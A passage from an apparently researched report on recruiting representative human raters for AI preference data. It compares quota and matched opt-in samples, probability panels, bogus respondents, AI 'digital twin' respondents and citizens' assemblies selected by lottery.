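Each d measures how far apart the two people are on one attribute, such as age or years of education, and each w is the importance YouGov gives that attribute. A 34-year-old can therefore stand in for a 36-year-old who is similar in other ways, which a quota with a boundary at 35 would not allow. A very large w forces a nearly exact match on that attribute.

Bucknell University's *About This YouGov Survey* describes a typical case. YouGov interviewed 1,081 people and kept the 1,000 who best matched the template on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted their answers to reduce the remaining differences.

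YouGov also selects part of its panel for each survey and says that only those members can answer, so places don't go to whoever responds first. But anyone can join the panel. When more members fit than a survey needs, YouGov considers how reliably they have answered past invitations, among other factors, according to its *Methodology* page. That may favour people who like taking surveys.

Matched samples can be accurate. *Non-probability samples*, from the textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes Ansolabehere and Schaffner's (2014) comparison of three 2010 surveys of about 1,000 people each, conducted by post, by telephone and on a matched online panel. The postal and online surveys differed from high-quality benchmarks by an average of 3 percentage points, and the telephone survey by 4. The postal survey took eight months, while the online one was much faster and the cheapest of the three. The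 benchmarks included official surveys on employment and health, which mostly record facts about people's lives, so a panel that matches them may still be off on questions of value.

### What quotas and matching assume

Quotas and matching both assume that, within each category, people who volunteer answer on average like those who don't. YouGov calls this assumption ignorability. Volunteers and non-volunteers can differ, as long as the quota attributes capture every difference that affects the answer.

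The arithmetic shows why nothing weaker will do. Let W be a cell's share of the population, p the share of everybody in the cell who prefers A, and q the share of the volunteers in the cell who do. If every cell is full, then apart from random error

error = sum over all cells of W × (q − p)

The quotas set each W correctly but don't correct the difference between q and p. In each cell, that difference follows Meng's formula, with ρ now the correlation between taking part and the answer among people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. Errors in different cells could cancel out, but an organiser can't count on that, because whatever draws one kind of person to a platform will often do so at every age and in both sexes.

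Quotas can make an estimate worse. In the example at the start of this section, 45% of older adults preferred A. Suppose the few older people on the platform are unusual, and 70% of them prefer A. The estimate from the unbalanced pool is then 67%. Filling 70% of the places with older raters gives these unusual people more weight and raises the estimate to 68.5%, further from the true 51%.

The assumption can also hold for one question and fail for another. *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013), a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, notes that volunteer samples have often done well in election polls, but that the evidence is less clear for surveys on many subjects. A pollster who wants one figure can choose attributes that predict how people vote, but a developer collects ratings on thousands of topics,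 and the attributes that matter for an answer about assisted dying may not matter for one about immigration.

Baker and colleagues trace the problem to a sample that Gini and Galvani described in 1929, which matched Italy's national averages on seven characteristics. In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman pointed out that the sample often matched the country poorly on other characteristics. His paper helped establish random sampling as the standard method in official statistics. Commercial pollsters in the United States kept using quotas until 1948.

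### The 1948 election polls

Before the 1948 presidential election, the three leading American pollsters forecast that the Republican Thomas Dewey would beat President Harry Truman. According to Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*, Archibald Crossley put Truman at 45% of the vote, George Gallup at 44% and Elmo Roper at 38%. Truman won with 50% to Dewey's 45%.

All three had used quotas. Interviewers had to find set numbers of men and women, young and old, and so on, but could choose which individuals to interview. Time's article about Gallup, *The Black & White Beans*, claimed that 3,000 people could safely stand in for the whole electorate if interviewers kept precisely to the percentages. It added that a poll is no better than its interviewers. An inquiry published in 1949 by Mosteller and colleagues found that interviewers had tended to pick somewhat better-educated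 and better-off people, which tilted the samples against Truman. They could do this and still meet their quotas for age and sex. On a crowdwork platform, the volunteers within each category select themselves by deciding whether to take part.

How much of the error came from quotas is still in dispute. *Bit by Bit* counts them as a cause. The inquiry did not blame quota sampling as such, and questioned it mainly because it gave no measure of how reliable the estimates were. Lusinchi argues in *Annals of Science* that the Social Science Research Council, which set up the inquiry, played down the quarrel over sampling. Congress was then debating whether to include the social sciences in the planned National Science Foundation, and the council did not want to advertise a split among researchers. Gallup blamed voters who changed their minds late in the campaign.

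In 1936, Gallup's quota poll predicted the right winner, while a magazine's poll with 2.3 million replies did not. The result showed that quotas could beat an enormous self-selected sample. Gallup's poll was praised for its accuracy, but Lusinchi notes that its figure was seven points off, a larger error than in 1948. In a closer race, an error that size would have led Gallup to predict the wrong winner.

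### Two quota samples compared

The best available evidence on what current quotas miss comes from a survey of American attitudes to AI by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, which put the same questions to two samples. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the results. In November and December 2024, the researchers surveyed 1,510 US adults through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option and 1,099 through the polling firm Ipsos and partner panels. The Ipsos sample had quotas for age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income.

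| | Ipsos and partners | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 51% | 50% |
| Aged 55 or over | 39% | 37% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 8% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
| Had talked with an AI or robot | 29% | 64% |
| Worked with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Had none of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |
| Supported a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

The two samples gave significantly different answers to 82% of the survey's items after the researchers weighted each sample to the census on the attributes it was meant to match. People on Prolific expressed less moral concern for AI systems and saw less risk in them. They were also more liberal and less religious.

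#### How much background explains

Pauketat and colleagues then used Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to test whether these differences in background accounted for the differences in attitudes. They first estimated how much an attitude changed with each characteristic, such as how much moral concern for AI rose with exposure to stories and news about it. They then multiplied each estimate by the difference between the two samples' averages for that characteristic. The sum of these products is the gap that would exist if people with the same background answered alike in both samples. The rest of the gap is the difference in attitudes between people in the two samples who have the same measured characteristics.

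The Ipsos sample averaged 2.94 on the index of moral concern and the Prolific sample 2.51, a gap of 0.43. The measured characteristics, including age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI, explained 4.3% of the gap, or about 0.02.

On four of the other five indices, the explained share was negative. One of these measured how much of a mind respondents thought AI systems have, and the Ipsos sample scored 45.6 against Prolific's 40.6. People with more exposure to AI tended to score higher on this index, and Prolific's users had more exposure, so a developer who knew only the make-up of the two samples would have wrongly expected Prolific's users to score higher. The explained share was −44%, which means that removing the differences in background would widen the gap from 5.0 points to about 7.2.

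Besides any difference in opinion, the unexplained part includes the effects of combinations of characteristics, which the model left out, and of any difference in how carefully the two groups read the questions. Prolific has a reputation for attentive participants, and the study could not separate attention from attitude.

#### How far the comparison can be trusted

Neither sample gives the true figures for the population. The Ipsos sample also came from standing panels that filled quotas, unlike the panel in the vaccination surveys, which Ipsos had recruited from a national address list. It missed one of its own targets, since 47% of its members reported an income of $100,000 or more, compared with 39% in the census. Only 6% did on Prolific, and the gap is so large that members of the two samples may not have reported income in the same way. Support for a ban among all American adults could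 lie between 57% and 66%, or outside that range. The comparison shows that results from two samples that both pass as nationally representative can differ by nine points, so at least one of them must be wrong.

The 82% figure doesn't measure how large the differences were. After weighting, the samples were as precise as random samples of 1,023 and 1,269 people. At those sample sizes, a gap of just over four points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question is statistically significant. Some of the significant differences may therefore be too small to matter, though the gap on the ban is twice that threshold.

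The survey also asked about attitudes to AI. Experience with AI probably affects these attitudes more than it affects people's judgment of an answer on assisted dying, so ratings of AI answers could differ less between the two samples. On some questions the ratings could differ more, because regular chatbot users have learned what to expect from an answer and may have come to like a style that puts off newcomers.

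### What quotas remove and what they leave

Quotas bring a sample close to the population on the attributes they cover. The Prolific sample was within three percentage points of the census on every age group and within one point on sex, so it corrected the surplus of young adults found in many crowdwork pools. Differences between the sample's ratings and the population's that come from age or sex alone would largely disappear.

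The sample only partly matched the census on ethnicity. Prolific's five groups (White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other) follow the recommendations of the UK's Office for National Statistics and include no Hispanic category. Hispanic people made up 19% of American adults in the census figures but 8% of the sample. Because the quotas did not count Hispanic people separately, Prolific could fill every quota without correcting the shortage.

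The quotas did not cover religion. Pauketat and colleagues counted 36% of the Prolific sample and 22% of the Ipsos sample as non-religious. The Ipsos figure leaves out atheists because the researchers listed only groups above 5%, so the real gap was probably between 9 and 14 points. If non-religious people were 35 points more likely than others to prefer answer A on assisted dying, that gap alone would move the result by 3 to 5 points.

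Volunteers also tend to be more involved in public life than other people. Most panel companies set quotas on some combination of age, gender and region, according to Pew Research Center, and none of these measures civic engagement. When Pew compared nine samples of volunteers with official benchmarks, eight overstated how many people were registered to vote, and all nine overstated how many always vote in local elections. Pew's own panel, which it recruits at random, also overstated both, so the skew is not limited to quota samples. It could affect ratings of political answers, because people who follow politics closely may want more detail and notice slights to their side that others would miss.

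An organiser could add some of the missing attributes. Prolific plans to include education. The US census does not collect data on religion, but a quota for it is feasible if a good survey provides the population figures. A quota for familiarity with AI is harder, because familiarity is changing so fast that a quota based on data from late 2024 would already be badly out of date.

Organisers can't set a quota for willingness to do online tasks. YouGov says it can't match people on computer use for a similar reason. Everyone on its panel has some experience with computers, so no panel member matches a person who has none. Likewise, every rater on a crowdwork platform is willing to read AI answers on a screen for a small payment. People who would never sign up may judge those answers differently, and an organiser can include them only by recruiting from a list they did not have to join.

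## Samples drawn at random from the population

People who would never sign up to a survey site can still become raters if an organiser contacts them. In the United States, organisers usually write to home addresses chosen at random from the Postal Service's list, which covers between 90% and 98% of the population. The people who reply and agree to answer further surveys form a probability panel. Two large examples are the American Trends Panel, which Pew Research Center uses for its polls, and AmeriSpeak, which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs for its own studies and for clients.

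### From an address to a panel

Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* explains that nobody can volunteer for the panel. Instead, Pew sends each selected household a letter with a small payment in advance, and asks the adult with the next birthday to complete a survey. It then invites that adult to join the panel, which has roughly 10,000 members. Without the birthday rule, the person in the household who most enjoys surveys would tend to reply.

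Pew has tried several ways of including people who don't use the internet. Until 2016 it mailed them paper questionnaires. It then gave offline households a tablet and a data plan, but found that this worked less well than it had hoped. Since mid-2024, people joining the panel have been able to choose phone interviews, and 126 of the 3,488 respondents to a June 2026 survey answered by phone.

Some groups still decline more often than others. Pew pays between $5 and $20 per survey, offering more to people who are hard to reach, and it occasionally retires members of over-represented groups, such as the highly educated. It also weights the answers. For its June 2026 survey, Pew says it weighted on characteristics including religion, party, volunteering and frequency of internet use, none of which Prolific's standard quotas cover.

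NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025) describes two stages of recruitment. In the first, postcards, letters and phone calls bring in about 6% of households. To reach people who didn't respond, NORC then picks about one in five of the remaining households at random, sends them a new package by courier with a larger payment, and has interviewers knock on their doors. About 28% of these households join.

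NORC reports a recruitment rate of 32.9% for the years with a second stage. This roughly matches the rates for the two stages, since 6% plus 28% of the remaining 94% is 32%. The calculation counts each household in the second stage as five. Without that weighting, around 11% of the selected addresses joined. In 2015, for instance, NORC recruited about 7,000 households from some 60,000 addresses.

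NORC found that people in reluctant households, who joined only at the second stage of recruitment, were more conservative, more likely to attend church and less interested in the news than those who joined at the first. A panel that stopped recruiting after the first letters would have too few people from these reluctant households, which might shift its ratings of answers on contested questions such as assisted dying.

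### How many people take part

Pew reported that 86% of the panel members it invited to the June 2026 survey completed it. But most of the people Pew had originally approached were no longer there to invite:

| Step | Share who remain | Left from 1,000 approached |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the recruitment survey | 12% | 120 |
| Agreed to join the panel | 74% | 89 |
| Were still active in June 2026 | 40% | 36 |
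| Completed the survey | 86% | 31 |

The cumulative response rate is therefore 3%. Some of the loss at the third step occurs because Pew retires certain members and stops inviting those who skip an annual profile survey.

AmeriSpeak's cumulative response rate is typically 12% to 18%, but it is not comparable with Pew's. Since 2025, NORC has followed an industry standard that doesn't account for people who join a panel and later leave. By that standard, Pew's rate would be nearly 8%. For a 2025 AmeriSpeak survey of teenagers, NORC gave a cumulative rate of 10.3% with departures included, and leaving them out would raise it to 13.2%. NORC thinks the standard should change.

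### What random invitation still guarantees

Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, note that the organiser of a probability panel knows each address's chance of selection but not the chance that the person selected will join or keep answering. Meng showed that a random draw keeps ρ, the correlation between whether people take part and how they answer, close to zero. That result therefore applies to the people invited but doesn't extend to those who accept.

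Refusals can bias a random sample as much as self-selection biases a crowdwork pool. Suppose the public is evenly split between answers A and B, and 3.3% of the people who prefer A take part, against 2.4% of those who prefer B. Then 58% of the panel will prefer A, the same error as in the earlier example of a crowdwork pool. If both groups take part at 3%, the error disappears. The error depends on how differently the two groups respond, which can't be determined from a low response rate alone.

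Random invitation changes who can take part. Everyone on a crowdwork platform was willing to look for paid online tasks. An unexpected letter also reaches many people who were unwilling to do so, and they may refuse for reasons that have little to do with their opinions, such as a busy week. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 1,568 of the 3,488 respondents did not use AI chatbots. Such people would be scarce among online workers, though a developer whose target population is chatbot users would not need them.

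The organiser of a random sample has a list of the addresses that did not respond. NORC can send interviewers to a random selection of them and learn how the people who join late differ from those who joined earlier. A crowdwork platform can't make this check because it has no list of the people who never signed up.

Random invitation also limits fraud. In a May 2026 Pew Research Center *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees the centre's methods, compares what cheats could earn. Someone with five automated accounts on opt-in sites, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, for an average of $11 each, so a cheat could make at most about $22 a month.

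### Comparisons with official figures

In the summer of 2021, Mercer and Lau gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 American adults each. Three came from probability panels, including Pew's, and three from opt-in suppliers that set quotas for age by sex, ethnicity and education. They weighted all six in the same way and compared the results with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and official records, on subjects such as work, health and voting. For 25 of the benchmarks, they also had figures for separate groups.

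| Average error, in percentage points | Probability panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Hispanic adults | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Black adults | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| No more than high school | 3.6 | 6.8 |

The least accurate probability panel had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 5.0 for the most accurate opt-in sample. But among people aged 65 or over, the opt-in samples were off by only 2.6 points, almost as accurate as the panels.

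The panels did worse on turnout in the 2020 presidential election, which all three overstated by 8 or 9 points. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the official figure. People who vote also seem more willing to join a panel, and weighting on voter registration and volunteering did not remove the excess of voters.

Pew has a stake in this comparison, since it runs one of the panels and designed the weighting for it. Mercer and Lau acknowledge that other weights or benchmarks could change the ranking. Most earlier studies point the same way, but Kennedy, in *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*, lists two that found opt-in surveys just as accurate, one of them by Ansolabehere and Schaffner. Pew's benchmarks, like theirs, mostly record facts rather than values.

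### Bogus respondents

Much of the error in the opt-in samples probably came from people who answered falsely. The questionnaire had 16 yes-or-no questions, many about uncommon experiences, and 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least ten. The share was 15% among those who gave their age as 18 to 29 and 19% among those who said they were Hispanic. In the probability panels, the share was between 1% and 2%. Between 6% and 9% of each opt-in sample claimed to have received three or four different government benefits in the past year, which is true of about one American adult in a thousand.

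Mercer and Lau call such people bogus respondents, who want the reward and may say "yes" to avoid being screened out of a survey. They probably lie about their age and ethnicity too, so the figures are not evidence that young or Hispanic people are careless. The oldest group may have looked so accurate because the questionnaire listed recent birth years first, and a person in a hurry would have had to scroll to claim to be over 65.

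Bogus respondents also undermine quotas. An organiser who needs 165 Hispanic raters in a sample of 1,000 may fill every place and still have far fewer who are actually Hispanic. Weighting can't help, because it relies on the same false descriptions respondents give of themselves.

A few such respondents can make a rare opinion look much more common than it is. In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that result almost certainly wrong. The figure was about 3% in Pew's probability panel, according to UnHerd. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, WPXI reported.

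Screening removes only some bogus respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents. One used four trap questions, such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station (10% said they had) or used Fizzypress, an invented social network (6%). Removing the 18% who fell for at least one trap cut the share who said "yes" to nearly everything from 7% to 1%, but cut the share who gave nonsensical or otherwise suspect written answers only from 12% to 7%. A commercial screening service did about as well but rejected nearly half the sample. Matching people's names and addresses to voter records made the problem worse, because many honest respondents refused to give their details.

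If a developer shows two AI answers in random order, bogus raters who always pick the first one pull the result toward an even split. Suppose 70% of Hispanic adults prefer answer A, but 30% of the raters who call themselves Hispanic are bogus. The recorded share would then be 64%. This error is smaller than in some of the polls, but it makes differences between groups look smaller than they are. When raters instead judge whether a single answer is harmful, a habit of saying "yes" would make the answer look more harmful than people think it is.

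### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) uses Pew's American Trends Panel as a reference standard for language models. Its test, OpinionQA, consists of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 of Pew's polls. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability each model gave to each option, and compared these probabilities with the spread of answers among the public and 60 demographic groups.

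The score for a model and a group is

alignment = 1 − average over questions of (distance between the two spreads / largest possible distance)

The distance, called the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest amount of shifting that would turn one spread of answers into the other, based on how many people would have to change their answer and by how many steps. Suppose 25% of adults strongly favour legal assisted dying, 35% favour it, 20% oppose it and 20% strongly oppose it, while a model always picks "favour". To match the model, 45% of people would have to move one step and 20% two steps, an average of 0.85 steps per person. The largest possible distance is three steps, so the score is 1 − 0.85/3, or 0.72. The model loses points even though it picked the most popular option, because its answers don't vary as the public's do.

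In 2023, the models' views differed from those of the typical demographic group about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change differed from each other. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not eliminate this difference. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left. People who were widowed or over 65 were among those whose views the models reflected worst. Developers have long since replaced these models.

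The 2026 paper *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* offers a partial replication. It ran a version of the test on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and obtained scores of 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. On a question with two options, the distance is the difference in percentages, so these scores are equivalent to an average miss of 29 points for Democrats and 34 for Republicans. The model still leans toward Democrats, but the lean is small compared with its distance from both parties. Part of that distance may arise because models tend to concentrate on one option, as in the example.

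### Opinions and preferences between answers

OpinionQA uses panel members' answers to Pew's survey questions, not their ratings of anything a model had written. Suppose 60% of adults favour legal assisted dying. A model that picked "favour" with a probability of 60% would match them perfectly. But if it argued for legalisation in 60% of conversations and against it in the rest, many users would get a one-sided answer they disliked. Most people on both sides might prefer an answer that set out both cases, but the poll didn't measure that. Two people who agree about the law may also disagree about whether an answer should mention religion or give advice.

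A panel could rate AI answers directly, but this would take its members more time than ordinary survey questions. The Conway Daily Sun cites a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. At $30,000, each person costs $30. If reading and comparing two answers takes two minutes, each person supplies five ratings at $6 apiece, twelve times the 50 cents in Ghafouri and colleagues' example. For panel members who take surveys by phone, an interviewer would also have to read both answers aloud. Leaving these members out would avoid this but exclude some of the people Pew and NORC work hardest to include.

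At these prices, a developer might use a probability panel to check a cheaper pool on a few hundred contested questions. A large gap between the two would be a reason to distrust the pool, even though the panel would not give a true population figure.

### AI-generated respondents

Some companies avoid the cost of recruiting people by asking a language model how people would answer, which is called silicon sampling. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For each of thousands of panel members, the researchers created a "digital twin", an instance of the model instructed to answer as that person would. The twins answered three surveys from January, March and April 2026.

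According to Pew, each profile given to the model included the person's background, past votes and 71 further variables from an earlier survey on political attitudes. A second model added observations about what the person might be like. Each twin also had access to its earlier answers as it went through the survey.

The twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12.4 percentage points, with 11.3, 14.7 and 11.2 points on the three surveys. The errors were larger for Republicans (16.1 points) and Black adults (15.1) than for Democrats (13.6) and white adults (12.5). Because each twin stood in for someone who had actually taken the survey, the luck of the draw can't explain the gap. The twins often turned a common view within a group into a nearly universal one, or relied on a stereotype:

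| | Panel members | AI respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic adults likely to follow the World Cup | 42% | 97% |
| Hispanic adults who think it extremely important that schools teach Spanish | 32% | 72% |
| Democrats who think billion-dollar fortunes are bad for the country | 45% | 86% |
| Republicans with a favourable view of Israel | 58% | 95% |

Pew simulated individuals, though its researchers note that asking a model to estimate a group's answers directly is generally more accurate for overall percentages. They also ran Claude on a low reasoning setting. However, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that newer models and combinations of models did not help in four experiments. The digital twins came within about two points of real polls on Donald Trump's approval rating, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent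 questions. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. The pattern is still plausible, because models can learn the answers to familiar questions from published polls.

No poll has covered preferences between two newly written AI answers, so these preferences are closer to the unfamiliar questions. If synthetic raters exaggerated agreement on them too, the reward model would be distorted. More than 90% of the Republican twins said that police should be able to stop and search anyone who fits a suspect's general description, compared with 69% of real Republicans. For a pair of answers, a 69% majority corresponds to a gap of 0.8 between the reward scores and a 90% majority to a gap of 2.2, so the language model would learn to favour one answer far more strongly than the group does.

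Pew tested opinions. Synthetic raters may do better at judging which answer is clearer, because most people agree on that. On contested questions, a developer would need real raters from each group to check whether the synthetic raters resemble them.

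## Deliberative mini-publics

Organisers choose the members of a deliberative mini-public by lottery, and the members hear evidence and debate it before they judge an answer. The raters described so far rely on what they already know. A random sample of adults rating two answers on assisted dying, for example, will include people who have never thought about the subject, and their choices count as much as anyone else's.

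The citizens' assembly is the best-known kind of mini-public. Governments have mostly used assemblies for advice on policy, according to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, and two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

A mini-public differs from an ordinary survey sample in who judges, because its members are chosen by lottery, and in what they know, because they are briefed and discuss the issue first. AI projects have tended to change only one of these. Meta briefed volunteers from an opt-in panel, while researchers at Google DeepMind recruited an assembly by lottery but gave it no briefing.

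### The two-stage lottery

Organisers first invite thousands of people at random. Those who accept form a pool and report characteristics such as their age and education. The organisers then draw the panel from this pool at random, but within quotas. A 40-seat panel might need between 19 and 21 women.

Organisers may want to limit how many municipalities they send invitations to. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proposes rules for dividing the invitations under this limit, such as never sending fewer to a larger municipality than to a smaller one, and tests them on data from Germany's assembly on nutrition.

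Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) report in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* that typically between 2% and 5% of those invited accept. That is close to the 3% cumulative response rate of Pew's panel. At 3%, an organiser who sends 10,000 letters gets about 300 volunteers for perhaps 40 seats.

Graduates accept invitations more often than other people, so the pool of volunteers usually has too many of them. Quotas can correct this, but organisers know little else about those who refuse, because only people who accept fill in the form. An invitation to spend several weekends discussing assisted dying will probably appeal most to people with strong feelings about it or personal experience of it. Organisers could leave the topic out of the letter, but people would then have to commit their weekends without knowing the subject.

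### How LEXIMIN shares out the seats

Before 2021, organisers filled panels one seat at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. The panels met the quotas, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues developed an algorithm called LEXIMIN to make these chances as equal as the quotas allow.

Suppose eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four, which must have two of each. Both non-graduates are certain of a seat. The eight graduates share the other two seats, so their chances average 0.25, but the quota would let an organiser always pick the same two graduates and give the other six no chance. LEXIMIN makes the smallest chance as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Here it gives every graduate a chance of 0.25.

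The calculation is harder when quotas overlap. Suppose a panel of two must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and also one man and one woman. The pool contains eight women with degrees and one person of each other kind. Only two kinds of panel are possible: a graduate woman with the non-graduate man, or the graduate man with the non-graduate woman. An organiser could toss a coin to decide between them, but LEXIMIN picks the pairing with a graduate woman eight times out of nine:

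| Chance of a seat | Coin toss | LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight graduate women | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| The graduate man | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| The non-graduate woman | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| The non-graduate man | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The smallest chance can't go above 0.11, because choosing graduate women more often would lower the graduate man's chance below that. A real pool has far too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN builds a short list, adding whichever permitted panel would most improve the chances, until no addition helps. It then draws one panel from the list.

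Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with the older method on data from ten real panels. One panel had 312 volunteers for 35 seats, so an equal chance would have been 11.2%. The older method gave the least likely volunteer at most a 0.32% chance, and LEXIMIN raised the minimum to 6.7%. The volunteers whom the older method nearly excluded tended to have several characteristics over-represented in the pool. If they also shared a distinctive view of assisted dying, almost every panel would have lacked that view.

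*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) points out that LEXIMIN raises low chances of selection without regard for high ones, which makes it vulnerable to volunteers who lie about themselves. In the example with overlapping quotas, the graduate man could raise his chance from 0.11 to 0.50 by claiming to have no degree, whereas under the coin toss he would gain nothing. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) makes the draw as random as the quotas permit rather than aiming for equal chances, so the organiser has to justify only the quotas.

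All these methods start from the pool of volunteers. They affect how fairly organisers treat the people who accepted, but they can't bring in the views of the 95% or more who did not.

### Attributes that the quotas leave out

In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a climate assembly balanced on demographics and party would also have the right mix of people who worry about climate change and people who don't. They treated 1,151 UK survey respondents as the pool and drew 250 panels of 40 people, comparing four methods. They measured how far each panel's levels of climate concern differed from the pool's using total variation distance, which is the share of seats that would have to go to people with a different level of concern for the panel to match the pool.

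| Quotas | Average distance | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform random draw) | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic attributes | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| Demographics and party | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did not help, and adding a party quota barely helped, even though party and climate concern were moderately correlated (0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1). Only a quota for climate concern made a large difference.

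The experiment covers only part of what quotas are for. It used the pool as its benchmark, so there was no skew in the pool for quotas to correct, and the distances reflect the luck of drawing 40 people. In practice, graduates are over-represented among volunteers. If graduates worry more about the climate, volunteers will include too many worried people, and a quota for education would correct some of that excess.

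Kalayci and colleagues also asked people which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. Each of a member's attributes matched the respondent's half the time, so the researchers could estimate how much each mismatch mattered. A difference in party put respondents off most. In a climate assembly, a difference in climate concern also mattered more than any demographic difference. Some respondents wanted qualities that no quota covers, such as a willingness to listen.

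Organisers have seldom set quotas for political views. One exception is the panel in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026). The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, balanced it on political views and climate concern as well as demographics. Long projects also risk losing members. Some left this panel as their circumstances changed, and the organisers found seven replacements through market research methods instead of a new lottery.

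For a panel on assisted dying, the equivalent would be a quota for people's existing opinions on the law, based on population figures from a good survey. A developer can do this for one topic, but not for the hundreds of contested topics that users raise with a chatbot.

### Measuring what deliberation changes

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, led by James Fishkin, uses a method called Deliberative Polling. Participants fill in a questionnaire and receive briefing materials, which set out proposals with arguments for and against. An advisory committee checks these materials beforehand. Participants then discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions, which they put to experts with competing views in a session with all the groups. Group discussions and expert sessions alternate, and participants fill in the questionnaire again at the end. At the lab's online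 events, software manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have said little and intervenes if someone is uncivil.

The same people answer both times, so the comparison holds constant who is judging. But views can also change because of the news, or because people have already thought about the questions once. The lab therefore has a control group answer both questionnaires without attending the event:

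effect of deliberating = (change among participants) − (change among controls)

If support for answer A on assisted dying rose from 50% to 60% among participants and from 50% to 53% among controls, the estimated effect of taking part would be 7 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if support among participants would also have risen by 3 points if they had stayed at home.

### Meta's Community Forums

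Meta has held several of these events with the lab under the name Community Forums. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Meta describes them as a complement to the advice it gets from experts and others.

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend on 38 proposals about chatbots, including how human they should seem and whether they should discuss topics that some people find offensive. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, explain that participants came from YouGov's opt-in panels, so the forum did not use a civic lottery. YouGov surveyed 16,344 people, and about a third were interested in taking part:

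| | Invited to deliberate | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 3,974 | 1,502 |
| Took part to the end | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| Share | 39% | 74% |

The controls had also said they were interested, which makes them a better comparison than the general public. However, 61% of the people invited to deliberate dropped out, compared with 26% of the controls. People who gave up a weekend may have followed AI news more closely than the average control. Their views might then have changed more even without the event, and subtracting the controls' change would wrongly attribute the difference to the event.

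Chang and colleagues think the results generalise to each country's population, because YouGov weighted the participants on characteristics such as age, gender and education. This weighting would not correct for an interest in AI. Before the event, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, 59.5% of the American participants had used it or a similar chatbot. The forum therefore probably attracted people already curious about the technology. By the second survey, the share had risen to 71.3%.

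A forum in October 2024 dealt with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. It involved about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, an article from the institute that houses the lab. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports how their views changed:

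| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide what to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| The user controls processing and recording | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| No rules for use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Companies set the rules for use in public | 22.7% | 23.9% | 58.7% | 63.2% |
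| Governments set the rules for use in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 48.8% | 46.4% |

These figures cover participants only, without subtracting any change among the controls. On the first proposal, opposition rose by 18 points, support fell by only about two, and the share of people who were neutral or had no opinion fell by about 16. Many people seem to have formed a view during the event rather than switched sides. A developer would want this if some recorded preferences are non-attitudes, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in crowdwork data.

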